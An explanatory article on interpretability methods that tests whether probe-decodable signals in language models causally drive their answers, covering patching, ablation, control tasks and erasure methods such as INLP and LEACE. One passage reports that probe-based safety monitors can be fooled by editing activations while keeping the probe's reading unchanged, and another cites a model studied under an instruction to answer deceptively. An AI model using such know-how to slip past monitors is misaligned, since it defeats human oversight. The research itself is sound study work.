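# Testing whether a decodable signal drives a language model's classifications: interventions on residual-stream directions and sparse features

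## From a readable signal to a causal claim

Interpretability research studies how a neural network computes its outputs from the numbers inside it. It often finds that a simple classifier trained on those numbers can predict a property of the input, such as whether a statement is true or a review is favourable. This does not show whether the network uses that property to produce its answer. To find out, researchers intervene by changing the internal signal while the network is running and measuring the effect on its answer.

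### How a language model classifies

A transformer language model takes in a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every possible next token. At each token position it keeps a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers, its activation. The vector starts out as a representation of the token alone, and every layer then adds something to it. An attention layer adds information collected from other positions, and an MLP layer, a small network that works on one position at a time, adds the result of its own computation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the name residual stream for this running sum. For position $t$ and block $\ell$, with $a$ for the attention output and $u$ for the MLP output,

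$$h_t^{(\ell+1)} = h_t^{(\ell)} + a_t^{(\ell)} + u_t^{(\ell)}.$$

Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it. A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite, so information that an early layer wrote may still be in the stream twenty layers later, even if no later component has used it.

After the last block the model rescales the vector at the final position and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. The results are the logits, which a softmax turns into probabilities. To get a classifier out of this, a researcher writes a prompt that one of two answer tokens would naturally continue and compares the two logits. Their difference is the margin. With "great" and "terrible" as the answers,

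$$M(x) = \text{logit}(\text{great}) - \text{logit}(\text{terrible}).$$

The two probabilities share the same softmax denominator, so the margin equals the logarithm of their ratio, the log odds. A positive margin means the model assigns "great" the higher probability.

An intervention can shift the margin without changing its sign, so it can have a real effect even if it flips no answers. The average change in the margin measures the size of the shift, and the flip rate measures the share of inputs whose answer changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) use both measures in *Decodability is Not Causality* for a model that answers True or False to factual statements. One of their interventions flipped no answers in two of the twelve categories of statement, and they suggest that the margins there were too large for a small change to carry them across zero.

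### The movie-review task

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) built a small task that later work has reused. The model predicts the next word of a templated review such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". Each review combines one of 85 adjectives (55 for training, 30 for testing) with one of eight verbs of matching sentiment. The expected next word is one like "great" if the review is favourable and one like "terrible" if it is unfavourable.

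Replacing "incredible" with "horrible" and "enjoyed" with "hated" gives a second review with the same length and format. The two reviews form a minimal pair, so any difference between the model's activations on them comes from the sentiment words. A researcher runs the model on one review, the base input, and intervenes by replacing activations with values from the other, the source input.

Even in this toy setting, sentiment spreads across several token positions. Tigges and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about a hundred million parameters, attention heads copy sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the last occurrence of "movie", and the heads that produce the answer draw on all three positions.

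### Probes, directions and features

A probing classifier, in the account that Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives of the method, is a second model that takes the activations of the first and predicts some property from them. The first model stays frozen. A linear probe does this with a single weighted sum. For a yes-or-no property it estimates

$$P(\text{favourable} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b),$$

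where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. Dividing $w$ by its length gives a direction $d$, a unit vector in activation space. The number $d^\top h$ is the activation's coordinate along that direction, and the hope is that it measures sentiment: high for favourable reviews, low for unfavourable ones. If a probe can predict the property, the property is decodable.

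A sparse feature is also a direction, though no one chooses its meaning in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$ and approximates each activation $h$ as $\sum_i f_i d_i$, where only a few of the strengths $f_i$ are above zero on any given input.

### Why a good probe is weak evidence of use

Suppose a linear probe on the residual stream at the adjective sorts the reviews almost perfectly. This could happen in several ways even if the model's answer doesn't depend on the signal the probe detects.

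The probe may have learned the task from its own labelled examples. If the activations identify the input well enough, it can learn a mapping from inputs to labels that the language model never computes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, make the general point that when a representation preserves everything about the input, an expressive enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Linear probes can also do this, though to a lesser extent. The activations of GPT-2 small have 768 coordinates, which is enough for a flat boundary to separate 55 vectors under any labelling, even a random one, as long as there are no accidental dependencies among the vectors. Perfect accuracy on the 55 training adjectives would therefore not be evidence that the model computes the labels, so the probe has to be tested on adjectives it has not seen.

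The property may instead be only correlated with what the model uses. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) notes that a probe for grammatical category may succeed because the activations encode which word is present, and the word indicates its category. Similarly, in the movie reviews, a model could favour "great" because "enjoyed" often precedes it in ordinary text, without computing anything general enough to be called sentiment, and a sentiment probe would score just as well.

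The remaining possibility is that the information is present but the model does not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) created this situation deliberately in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and for some of the networks they kept only sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the decision. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same architecture trained on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs and 50% by chance. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. In a companion comparison, starting from random vectors cut the accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. These networks were small and predate current models, so the figures should not be applied to large language models. The mechanism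 probably does apply, because pretraining on all kinds of text rewards encoding many properties that a particular classification does not need.

More recent cases come from larger models. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials on which a model picked the wrong value from several candidates. A linear probe on the final-layer residual stream recovered the right value on those trials with 0.739 accuracy, 37 times chance. The paper describes such information as "present but not used". That description is a little stronger than the evidence supports, since the information may have raised the correct value's logit, but not enough for the model to pick it.

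*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares probes with interventions layer by layer. In Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text, a probe reached an accuracy of 1.000 at all 32 layers, while intervening along a single axis had its largest effect at layer 5. A probe that read only the coordinate along that axis was a somewhat better guide to the intervention's effect. It was informative in the first half of the network but did not single out layer 5. In a second model, BAGEL, probe accuracy varied between layers, but intervening along one direction had no effect at any layer.

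Belinkov's review includes both cases where the model uses the information a probe finds and cases where it does not. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a model's activations, and the model got better at subject-verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues used a method called amnesic probing to delete properties that probes had found. Deleting a property that probes detected accurately did not reliably cause a large loss of performance, so probe accuracy alone does not show whether the model uses the information.

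### What control tasks can settle

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks as a check on probes that learn the task themselves. They worked on part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, a recurrent language model of 2018. Each word in the vocabulary received a random label from the same set of 45 that the real task uses, and it kept that label in every sentence. The labels have no connection to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and remembering what it was assigned. Hewitt and Liang call the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity. (The selectivity of an intervention is a separate notion, concerned with side effects.)

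| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes score almost the same on the real task, but the MLP memorises random labels far better, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo. The control also changed a comparison between layers. A linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer and that the probe relied on it.

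*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a worked solution will correct a failed answer when copied into another run. Early states do this more often than late ones, so a probe could score well from position alone. To control for this, the paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the shuffled ones by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one.

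Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence, such as the sentiment of a review. The control score is also uninformative if all the test adjectives are new, because their random labels are then unpredictable by construction and every probe scores at chance. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The paper attributes the score to the fact that random labels do not guarantee a representation free of information about them.

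The larger limit of a control task is that it doesn't measure the language model's own answer. It only changes the labels and retrains the probe, so a probe could pass every such control even if the model does not use the information the probe decodes.

### Stating the causal claim

To say that a signal drives the answer is to make a counterfactual claim about a particular model, task, direction and site. A site is the place where an intervention acts: a layer together with one or more token positions. The claim for the movie reviews runs as follows. *If the coordinate along $d$ at site $S$ took the value that it has on the opposite review, and everything else at the site stayed as it was, the margin would move towards the opposite answer by a substantial share of what a complete change of review produces.*

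The complete change supplies the yardstick. For a base input $x_b$ and a source input $x_s$, the total effect is

$$T = M(x_s) - M(x_b).$$

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use it as their unit of measurement, with the margin always oriented towards the source's answer so that $T$ normally comes out positive. Only part of it need pass through a given site. That part is the indirect effect through the site, and one measures it by copying the site's entire activation from the source run into the base run (whole-state patching). Copying the coordinate along $d$ alone replaces the base activation $h_b$ with

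$$h_b + d\,d^\top (h_s - h_b),$$

where $h_s$ is the activation on the source input. The resulting change in the margin is the direction's own effect.

In an invented example, the margin is $+3$ on the favourable review and $-2$ on the unfavourable one, so $T = -5$. Copying the whole activation at the site changes the margin to $-1$, an effect of $-4$, or 80% of the total. Copying only the coordinate changes it to $+1$, an effect of $-2$, or 40% of the total, and the model still answers "great".

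The effect of an intervention depends a good deal on where it is applied. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's version of the task, on the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the layer 2 activation at either the adjective or the verb moved the answer about half as far as copying the activations at all positions in that layer. The other word still contributed its original sentiment. A direction tested only at the adjective can therefore produce at most about half of the full effect, however accurately it captures sentiment there.

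The size of a causal effect matters as much as its existence. Tiwari and colleagues studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct under an instruction to answer deceptively. Their truth direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing this direction from the residual stream at layer 20 flipped 18.1% of the answers. The direction therefore affects the answers, but more than four fifths of them stayed the same without it at that layer.

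### Necessity and sufficiency

A signal is necessary for an answer if removing only that signal stops the model from giving the answer. It is sufficient if changing only that signal changes the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes a test for each. Noising copies activations from an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt, and shows which activations are necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies activations from the original prompt into a run on the altered one, and shows which are sufficient to restore the behaviour. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, labels its patching modes the same way.

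Sufficiency and necessity do not imply each other, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains why with logic gates. If a model answers "great" when either the adjective *or* the verb is favourable, making the adjective's signal favourable in an unfavourable review is sufficient for "great". Removing that signal from a favourable review does not change the answer, because the verb is still favourable. If a model instead requires both the adjective *and* the verb to be favourable, removing either signal prevents the answer "great", but supplying only one of them to an unfavourable review does not produce it. The roles of sufficiency and necessity also swap when the answer of interest is "terrible", because a model that needs only one favourable word for "great" needs two unfavourable words for "terrible".

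A real model can produce the *or* and *and* patterns by adding the words' effects, without anything like a gate. If each word in the invented example contributes exactly half of the total effect, a review with one favourable and one unfavourable word has a margin of $+0.5$, and the answer is "great". Judged by flips, either word is then sufficient for "great" and neither is necessary, as in the *or* case. If all the margins are 1 lower, the mixed review has a margin of $-0.5$, which gives the *and* pattern. The two cases differ only in a constant offset towards one answer word. Flip rates alone are not enough to distinguish such an offset from true redundancy, so studies must report the margins as well.

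Four kinds of intervention test these claims. Ablation and erasure test necessity by removing a direction's coordinate from the activations. Steering adds a multiple of the direction and tests whether the later layers respond to it. This bears on sufficiency, but the experimenter picks the strength, and ordinary inputs may never produce it. Activation patching along a direction copies the coordinate from a source run, so it tests sufficiency at a value that the model does produce, and the resulting effect can be divided by $T$. Switching off sparse features subtracts chosen terms $f_i d_i$ from the activation, which tests necessity at a finer grain by showing which parts of a signal the answer depends on. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, switching off the 16 features most closely aligned with the truth probe flipped 6.1% of the answers. Switching off 16 features that ranked high on both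 alignment with the probe and the True/False margin's sensitivity to them flipped 12.1%.

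## Choosing the direction to test

All of these interventions need a direction, or a small set of them, and the same labelled reviews can supply several candidates. A researcher can train a linear probe and use its weights, or compute the mean difference by subtracting the average activation of the unfavourable reviews from that of the favourable ones. Another candidate is the gradient of the margin, the direction in which a small change to the activation raises the margin fastest. Distributed alignment search (DAS) runs the intervention during training and adjusts a subspace until the output changes as desired.

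Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that these procedures use different information. Probes and mean differences depend only on the activations and their labels. A gradient also depends on the model's output, but not on the result of any intervention. DAS uses the effect of the intervention itself to search for a direction, so a large effect is partly a product of that search.

### Probe weights and mean differences

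It may seem that the probe weights and the mean difference should agree, since both come from the same activations and labels. A standard calculation shows when they don't. Suppose the activations in each class follow a normal distribution, with means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. By Bayes' rule, the log odds that a review with activation $h$ is favourable are

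$$-\tfrac12 (h-\mu_+)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_+) + \tfrac12 (h-\mu_-)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_-) + \text{const}.$$

Because both classes have the same $\Sigma$, the terms quadratic in $h$ cancel. With $\delta = \mu_+ - \mu_-$ for the mean difference, what remains is

$$\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} h + \text{const}.$$

This is a linear probe with weights $w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$. Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove in *The Geometry of Truth* that logistic regression finds this direction when data is unlimited and the classes have equal covariances.

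The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ matters when the noise in different coordinates is correlated. Take two coordinates, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. Sentiment shifts only the first, so $\delta = (1, 0)$. Then

$$\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

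The probe direction is 42 degrees away from the mean difference. The second coordinate has the same average in both classes and doesn't predict sentiment by itself. But when noise raises the first coordinate, it usually raises the second by a similar amount, so subtracting 0.9 times the second removes most of the noise. The variance falls from 1 to 0.19, which puts the class means 2.3 standard deviations apart instead of 1. With a threshold halfway between the means, accuracy rises from 69% to 87%.

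So the weight of −0.9 does not mean that sentiment lowers the second coordinate. Neuroimaging researchers, who face the same problem with brain recordings, call the weights that best extract a signal a filter and the change that the signal makes in the recording a pattern. Probe weights are a filter, while the mean difference estimates a pattern. High accuracy shows that the probe weights extract the signal, but adding them to the activations also changes coordinates that the property does not affect.

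The mean difference includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples, so if the favourable reviews in the sample happen to be longer, part of it will represent length. Neither direction depends on how the later layers use the activation. To first order, adding a vector $v$ changes the margin by $g^\top v$, where $g$ is the margin's gradient, which $\delta$ and $\Sigma$ do not determine.

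### Truth directions in LLaMA-2

The mean difference did best in an early comparison on true/false answers. Marks and Tegmark obtained directions from simple statements on one topic, such as "The city of Hanoi is in Poland", and tested them on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The prompt gave LLaMA-2 two translation statements labelled TRUE or FALSE and a third for it to label. They added each direction to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracted it at the end of true ones.

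They measured the change in the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, then divided it by the average gap in that difference between true and false statements. A score of 0 means no change, and a score of 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labelled true ones, or true statements FALSE as confidently as it labelled false ones. Each cell below gives the false-to-true score, then the true-to-false score.

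| Statements used to find the direction | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, mean difference | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
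| Likely and unlikely non-factual text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

In the 13B model, the mean difference had a larger effect than logistic regression in every comparison, often by a factor of three or more. Both kinds of probe classified the translation statements about equally well, so accuracy would not have revealed this difference. In the 70B model the gap was much smaller, and with the two sets of city statements, logistic regression moved true statements further towards FALSE than the mean difference did.

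Part of the gap may come from the size of the step rather than its direction. Marks and Tegmark scaled each step so that, as judged by the probe, it turned the average false statement into the average true one. The mean-difference step is therefore all of $\delta$, while the logistic-regression step is only the projection of $\delta$ onto the probe direction, which is shorter. In the two-coordinate example, the probe step is $(0.55, -0.50)$, which has length 0.74 instead of 1. If the later layers respond only to the first coordinate, this step produces 55% of the effect of the mean difference. If they respond to the same combination of coordinates as the probe, the two steps have equal effects. Also comparing steps of equal length would help separate the effects of size and direction.

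Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" training statements made the probes more accurate on the translations, but their directions had less effect in the 13B model. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this.

The direction in the last row came from non-factual text ending in either a likely or an unlikely word, so its labels had nothing to do with truth. The mean-difference version still moved the 13B model's answers by 0.70 and 0.54, perhaps because truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 on the translation statements. A direction can therefore change true/false answers without representing truth specifically. These experiments cover only very simple statements and one family of models from 2023, so they justify testing both kinds of direction but don't show that the mean difference always works better.

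### A probe direction with almost no effect

Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, report a wider gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses. The model has to calculate a duration, as in "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?". The answer is a number rather than one of two labels, but the question about the probe is the same. Gemma 2 2B answers 42% of these prompts correctly.

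The probe predicts the day of the year as a point on a circle, using its sine and cosine so that 31 December lies next to 1 January. At layer 1, its $R^2$ was 0.981. Removing the probe's subspace from the residual stream at that layer lowered the model's accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, about as much as removing a random subspace. Removing a four-dimensional subspace learned with a version of DAS lowered accuracy from 42% to 0%, and removing a two-dimensional one lowered it to 4%.

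They then measured the angle between the probe's subspace and the learned one. For subspaces with more than one dimension there are several such angles, found by pairing up the closest directions, and the paper averages them. The average was about 88 degrees. That sounds remarkable, but in a space with thousands of dimensions almost everything is nearly perpendicular. For two random $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space, the squared cosine of each angle averages $k/d$. Gemma's activations have 2,304 coordinates, so for $k = 2$ a typical angle is

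$$\arccos\sqrt{2/2304} \approx 88.3^\circ.$$

The probe's subspace is therefore no closer to the learned one than a random subspace would be. The same pattern appeared in three other models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, where removing a learned subspace lowered performance by 44 to 51 points and removing random ones had almost no effect. It also appeared in Gemma 2 2B on single-digit addition, where removing the learned subspace lowered performance by 68 points and removing the probe's subspace did not lower it.

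However, an angle close to the random value does not show that a subspace is unused. The paper includes this caveat, and its comparisons of four-dimensional subspaces provide counterexamples. INLP and LEACE, which appear in this table, are methods for erasing linearly decodable information.

| Subspace removed from Gemma 2 2B | Angle to the learned subspace | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
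| Day-of-year probe | 87.9° | 0.6 |
| INLP | 88.1° | 0.0 |
| LEACE | 86.8° | −1.0 (a gain) |
| Projection based on class means | 87.3° | 18.5 |
| Directions of greatest variance | 86.7° | 18.5 |
| Gradient of the loss | 85.3° | 5 to 6 |
| Learned subspace | 0° | 42.0 |

The projection based on class means is almost as far from the learned subspace as the probe is, but removing it lowered performance by 18.5 points. LEACE is slightly closer to the subspace, and applying it did not lower performance.

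The fall to 0% also needs a closer look, because training appears to have selected the subspace for the damage its removal does. DAS normally copies coordinates from a source input, whereas Fadnavis and colleagues trained their subspace by removing it. According to their text and pseudocode, training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer during the removal, which would find four dimensions that the model can do without. But the final losses they report are negative, about −105 for four dimensions, and a negative log-likelihood cannot be below zero. An appendix also calls the optimisation "ablation-maximising". They therefore appear to have reversed the sign in the actual run and searched for the subspace whose removal does the most damage.

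The 0% comes from 100 held-out questions, so the damage carries over to prompts that the search did not use. It also goes well beyond losing track of the dates. Removing the four dimensions raised the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer by 68.8, whereas a model guessing evenly among 365 durations would have a value of only 5.9. None of the outputs began with a readable integer. But the same ablation left accuracy at 100% on 160 simple arithmetic and counting prompts, so it did not disable the model's general ability to produce numbers.

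The random control is not fully matched either, because random subspaces of the same dimension contained about 4% of the activation's length, compared with 19% for the learned subspace. The result shows that removing these four dimensions severely disrupts the model's answers to duration prompts. Showing that the dimensions carry the dates or the duration would require copying their values from a prompt with different dates and getting that prompt's answer.

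The comparison also has a gap on the probe's side, because removing a probe's direction does not necessarily remove the information that the probe reads. In the two-coordinate example, removing the component along $(1, -0.9)$ leaves the class means 0.49 standard deviations apart along the remaining axis, enough for a new probe to classify about 60% of cases correctly. Researchers can check whether date information survives an ablation by refitting a probe afterwards. The results for INLP and LEACE strengthen the case against the circular day-of-year signal, since removing their subspaces did not reduce accuracy either. But a model could calculate durations from the month and the day of the month without using a position on a circle.

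Another reason not to read much into the probe's fit is that the same kind of probe also fits an untrained network well. In Pythia 1.4B, it reached an $R^2$ of 0.956 before any training, compared with 0.998 after training. The untrained network knows nothing about calendars, but its activations still depend on the tokens in the prompt. Dates in the same month share a token and lie close together in the year, which probably helps a probe predict dates it has not seen.

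The evidence suggests that Gemma 2 2B can answer these questions without the directions this probe uses at layer 1. This is a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim that the probe lies outside the model's computation. Fadnavis and colleagues also argue that the separation between the probe and the computation undermines probes as safety monitors. They edited the activations to shift the learned subspace by the equivalent of 71 days, while keeping the probe's reading within 5.7 days of the correct date. Someone who can edit activations can evidently mislead the probe, but the experiment does not show how often ordinary inputs would.

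### Decodable signals with little effect on the answer

A signal can have little effect on a classification because it represents a property other than the one that decides the answer. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model can complete with "justified" or "wrong". They wrote pairs of phrases that differed in a moral standard, in another standard such as etiquette or prudence, or in a descriptive quality. Five annotators checked the pairs, and 227 remained.

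The standard that applies to a phrase, such as morality, can be decoded from the models' hidden states. When asked what a phrase "is a matter of", the models also gave the annotators' standard the highest probability 81 to 92% of the time. To test whether the models' verdicts depend on this representation, Liga and colleagues used a linear approximation of the remaining layers to find the direction associated with moral words. In seven of eight models, removing this direction or replacing it with another standard's direction reduced the preference for the morally better phrase by only 2 to 11%. Removing a set of ten attention heads reduced the preference by a fifth to a quarter, for both moral and non-moral standards.

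The category therefore influences the verdict only slightly, which is unsurprising because recognising that a theft is a moral matter does not settle whether it was justified. A direction for the verdict has to separate the better phrase of each pair from the worse one. Liga and colleagues found such a direction, and adding it at the last token moved moral, other normative and descriptive judgments in all 14 models they studied.

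Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, similarly distinguishes a direction that tracks a moral question's framing (whether it appeals to rules or consequences) from one that tracks the verdict (whether the judgment is permissive or prohibitive). Each direction is almost uncorrelated with the property the other tracks ($|r| < 0.04$), so intervening on the framing direction would be a poor test of what drives the verdict. On newly worded questions, the framing direction only modestly outperformed baselines that use the words alone, so it may partly reflect vocabulary.

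A model can also give the wrong answer when a probe recovers the right one. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked eight models yes/no questions in which the evidence contradicts common sense, such as questions about a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer. They fitted the probe only to questions where evidence and common sense agree. On 80 contradictory questions, the probe recovered the answer supported by the evidence with at least 0.969 accuracy in every model, while the accuracy of the models' own answers ranged from 0.350 to 0.525.

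Ding and Zhang's interventions complicate the claim that the model encodes the right answer but does not output it. They intervened on the main direction of difference between prompts asking whether $A$ causes $B$ and prompts asking whether $B$ causes $A$, rather than on the probe's weights. At layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B, removing that direction reduced the divergence between the two prompts' next-token distributions by 96.3% across 30 commonsense pairs. Removing a random direction changed it by 0.7%. LEACE, which targets all linearly readable information about the label, reduced it by only 21.6%. The direction clearly affects the model's output, but the divergence covers every possible next token, not just Yes and No.

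Even large changes to the coordinate along the same direction shifted accuracy by at most 0.025. Replacing the entire activation at the last token with one from a matched commonsense question corrected 24 of the 42 contradictory questions that the model had got wrong, only slightly more than the 21 or so that a coin flip between Yes and No would correct. Patching in random activations corrected far fewer. However, layer 27 is so close to the output that copying the whole activation may largely copy the other question's answer.

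Ding and Zhang say that the single-coordinate test detected no effect at this sample size, but that an effect could still exist. A shift in the Yes/No margins that flipped no answers would also leave accuracy unchanged.

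## Removing a direction and checking that the information is gone

An ablation can show whether a model's answer depends on a signal only if it removes that signal completely. If a second copy of the information survives, the answer may stay the same even though the model relies on that information. An edit that also deletes other things may change the answer even when the model doesn't rely on the signal.

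### Zero and mean ablation

Zero ablation subtracts the activation's whole component along a unit direction $d$:

$$h' = h - d\,d^\top h.$$

Mean ablation instead sets the coordinate to its average $m$ over a reference set of inputs:

$$h' = h - d\,(d^\top h - m).$$

After zero ablation or mean ablation, every input has the same coordinate along $d$, so both remove the same information. They differ only in the value they set, and zero is often a poor choice. Suppose the coordinate averages 12 on favourable reviews and 8 on unfavourable ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Zero is far below anything the later layers normally receive. If they respond to low values by favouring "terrible", zero ablation pushes every answer towards "terrible", and half the answers may flip because of the unusually low value rather than the missing information. Mean ablation sets the coordinate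 to 10 for every review, halfway between the groups.

For mean ablation, the average squared size of the edit is the variance of the coordinate. For zero ablation, it is the variance plus $m^2$, where $m$ is the coordinate's mean. With equal numbers of each kind of review, that gives 5 for mean ablation and 105 for zero ablation. Belrose and colleagues (2023) prove more generally in *LEACE* that the smallest linear edit that erases a property leaves the average activation unchanged.

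The mean depends on the reference set. If nine out of ten of its reviews are favourable, $m$ is 11.6, and mean ablation makes unfavourable reviews look favourable. Using the midpoint between the two class averages avoids this.

### Amnesic probing

The amnesic probing experiments in Belinkov's review removed many directions rather than one. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, studied BERT, a 2018 language model with 768-dimensional activations, and asked whether it uses grammatical properties to predict words. Their procedure has four steps:

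1. Train a linear probe to confirm that the property is decodable.
2. Remove the property from the activations, run the rest of the model and measure how well it predicts words.
3. Remove the same number of random directions and compare the damage.
4. Supply the correct labels alongside the edited activations and retrain the layers that follow. If accuracy returns, the missing labels are enough to account for the loss.

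For the second step they used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. INLP trains a linear probe and projects the activations onto its nullspace, the set of vectors that the probe's weights map to zero. That probe can no longer predict the property, but a new one often can, so INLP repeats the process on the projected activations until no new probe does better than guessing the most common label. Each round removes one direction if the property has two classes, and up to one per class if it has more.

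Removing coarse part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) took 264 directions and lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing 264 random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. The accuracies are high because the word to predict was visible in the input. A probe could also detect where phrases begin, with 85.1% accuracy compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common label. But removing that information left word-prediction accuracy at 94.2%.

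Erasing grammatical dependencies, such as whether a word is the subject of a verb, required removing 738 of the 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12.3%, and restoring the labels raised it only to 73.8%. Because so little of the activation was left, the experiment provides little evidence about dependencies in particular.

### Refitting the probe

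Jiang (2026) writes in *Refit the Probe* that removing only a single probe's direction is more common than full amnesic probing. To check whether this removes the information, Jiang trains a new probe on the ablated activations.

The experiments use small networks with four layers and 128-dimensional activations, trained on three tasks. In Parity, the network outputs at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In $S_3$, it tracks the order of three objects as they are rearranged, which gives six possible answers. In Dyck-2, it outputs the nesting depth of a sequence of two kinds of brackets, with eleven possible answers. Jiang trained five architectures on each task, including transformers and Mamba, with four random seeds each. Mamba is a recurrent design that carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention.

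In the transformer trained on Dyck-2, probe accuracy at the first layer was 1.000 both before the ablation and after refitting the probe. In the Mamba model trained on Parity, it was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. In 58 of the 60 networks, removing one direction left the refitted accuracy within 0.02 of its starting value. Both exceptions were Mamba models trained on Parity, and accuracy changed substantially in only one of them. Refitted probes also recovered accuracy after all of a multi-class probe's directions were removed at once.

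Jiang explains this with a two-coordinate example. Let the activation store a binary label $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and suppose the probe reads only the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read $y$ from the second coordinate. If the model's later layers use the first coordinate, its accuracy collapses even though the label is still available. If they use the second, nothing happens even though the model depends on the label. Neither outcome shows whether the model needs $y$. (A regularised probe would normally weight both coordinates equally, so the example shows what can go wrong rather than what usually does.)

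Jiang then ran INLP until a new probe's accuracy fell to chance or the method had removed 100 directions, and compared the results with those from removing random subspaces of the same dimension. In the table, the task loss is the fall in accuracy divided by the original model's margin over chance, so a loss of 1 means that accuracy has fallen to chance. The last four rows come from two pretrained models, the transformer Pythia-160M and a Mamba with 130 million parameters. Jiang fine-tuned both on the tasks and raised the limit to 256 of their 768 dimensions. All figures are averages over four seeds.

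| Task and model | Directions removed | Refitted probe accuracy | Task loss | Task loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, small transformer | 96 | 0.656 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity, small Mamba | 72 | 0.512 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Parity, small Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Parity, small LSTM | 100 | 0.859 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| $S_3$, small transformer | 96 | 0.194 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
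| $S_3$, small Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.184 | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| Dyck-2, small transformer | 100 | 0.314 | 0.932 | 0.586 |
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 140 | 0.538 | 0.713 | 0.024 |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 255 | 0.635 | 0.886 | 0.013 |
| Dyck-2, Pythia-160M | 256 | 0.420 | 0.918 | 0.418 |
| Dyck-2, Mamba-130M | 256 | 0.492 | 0.713 | 0.103 |

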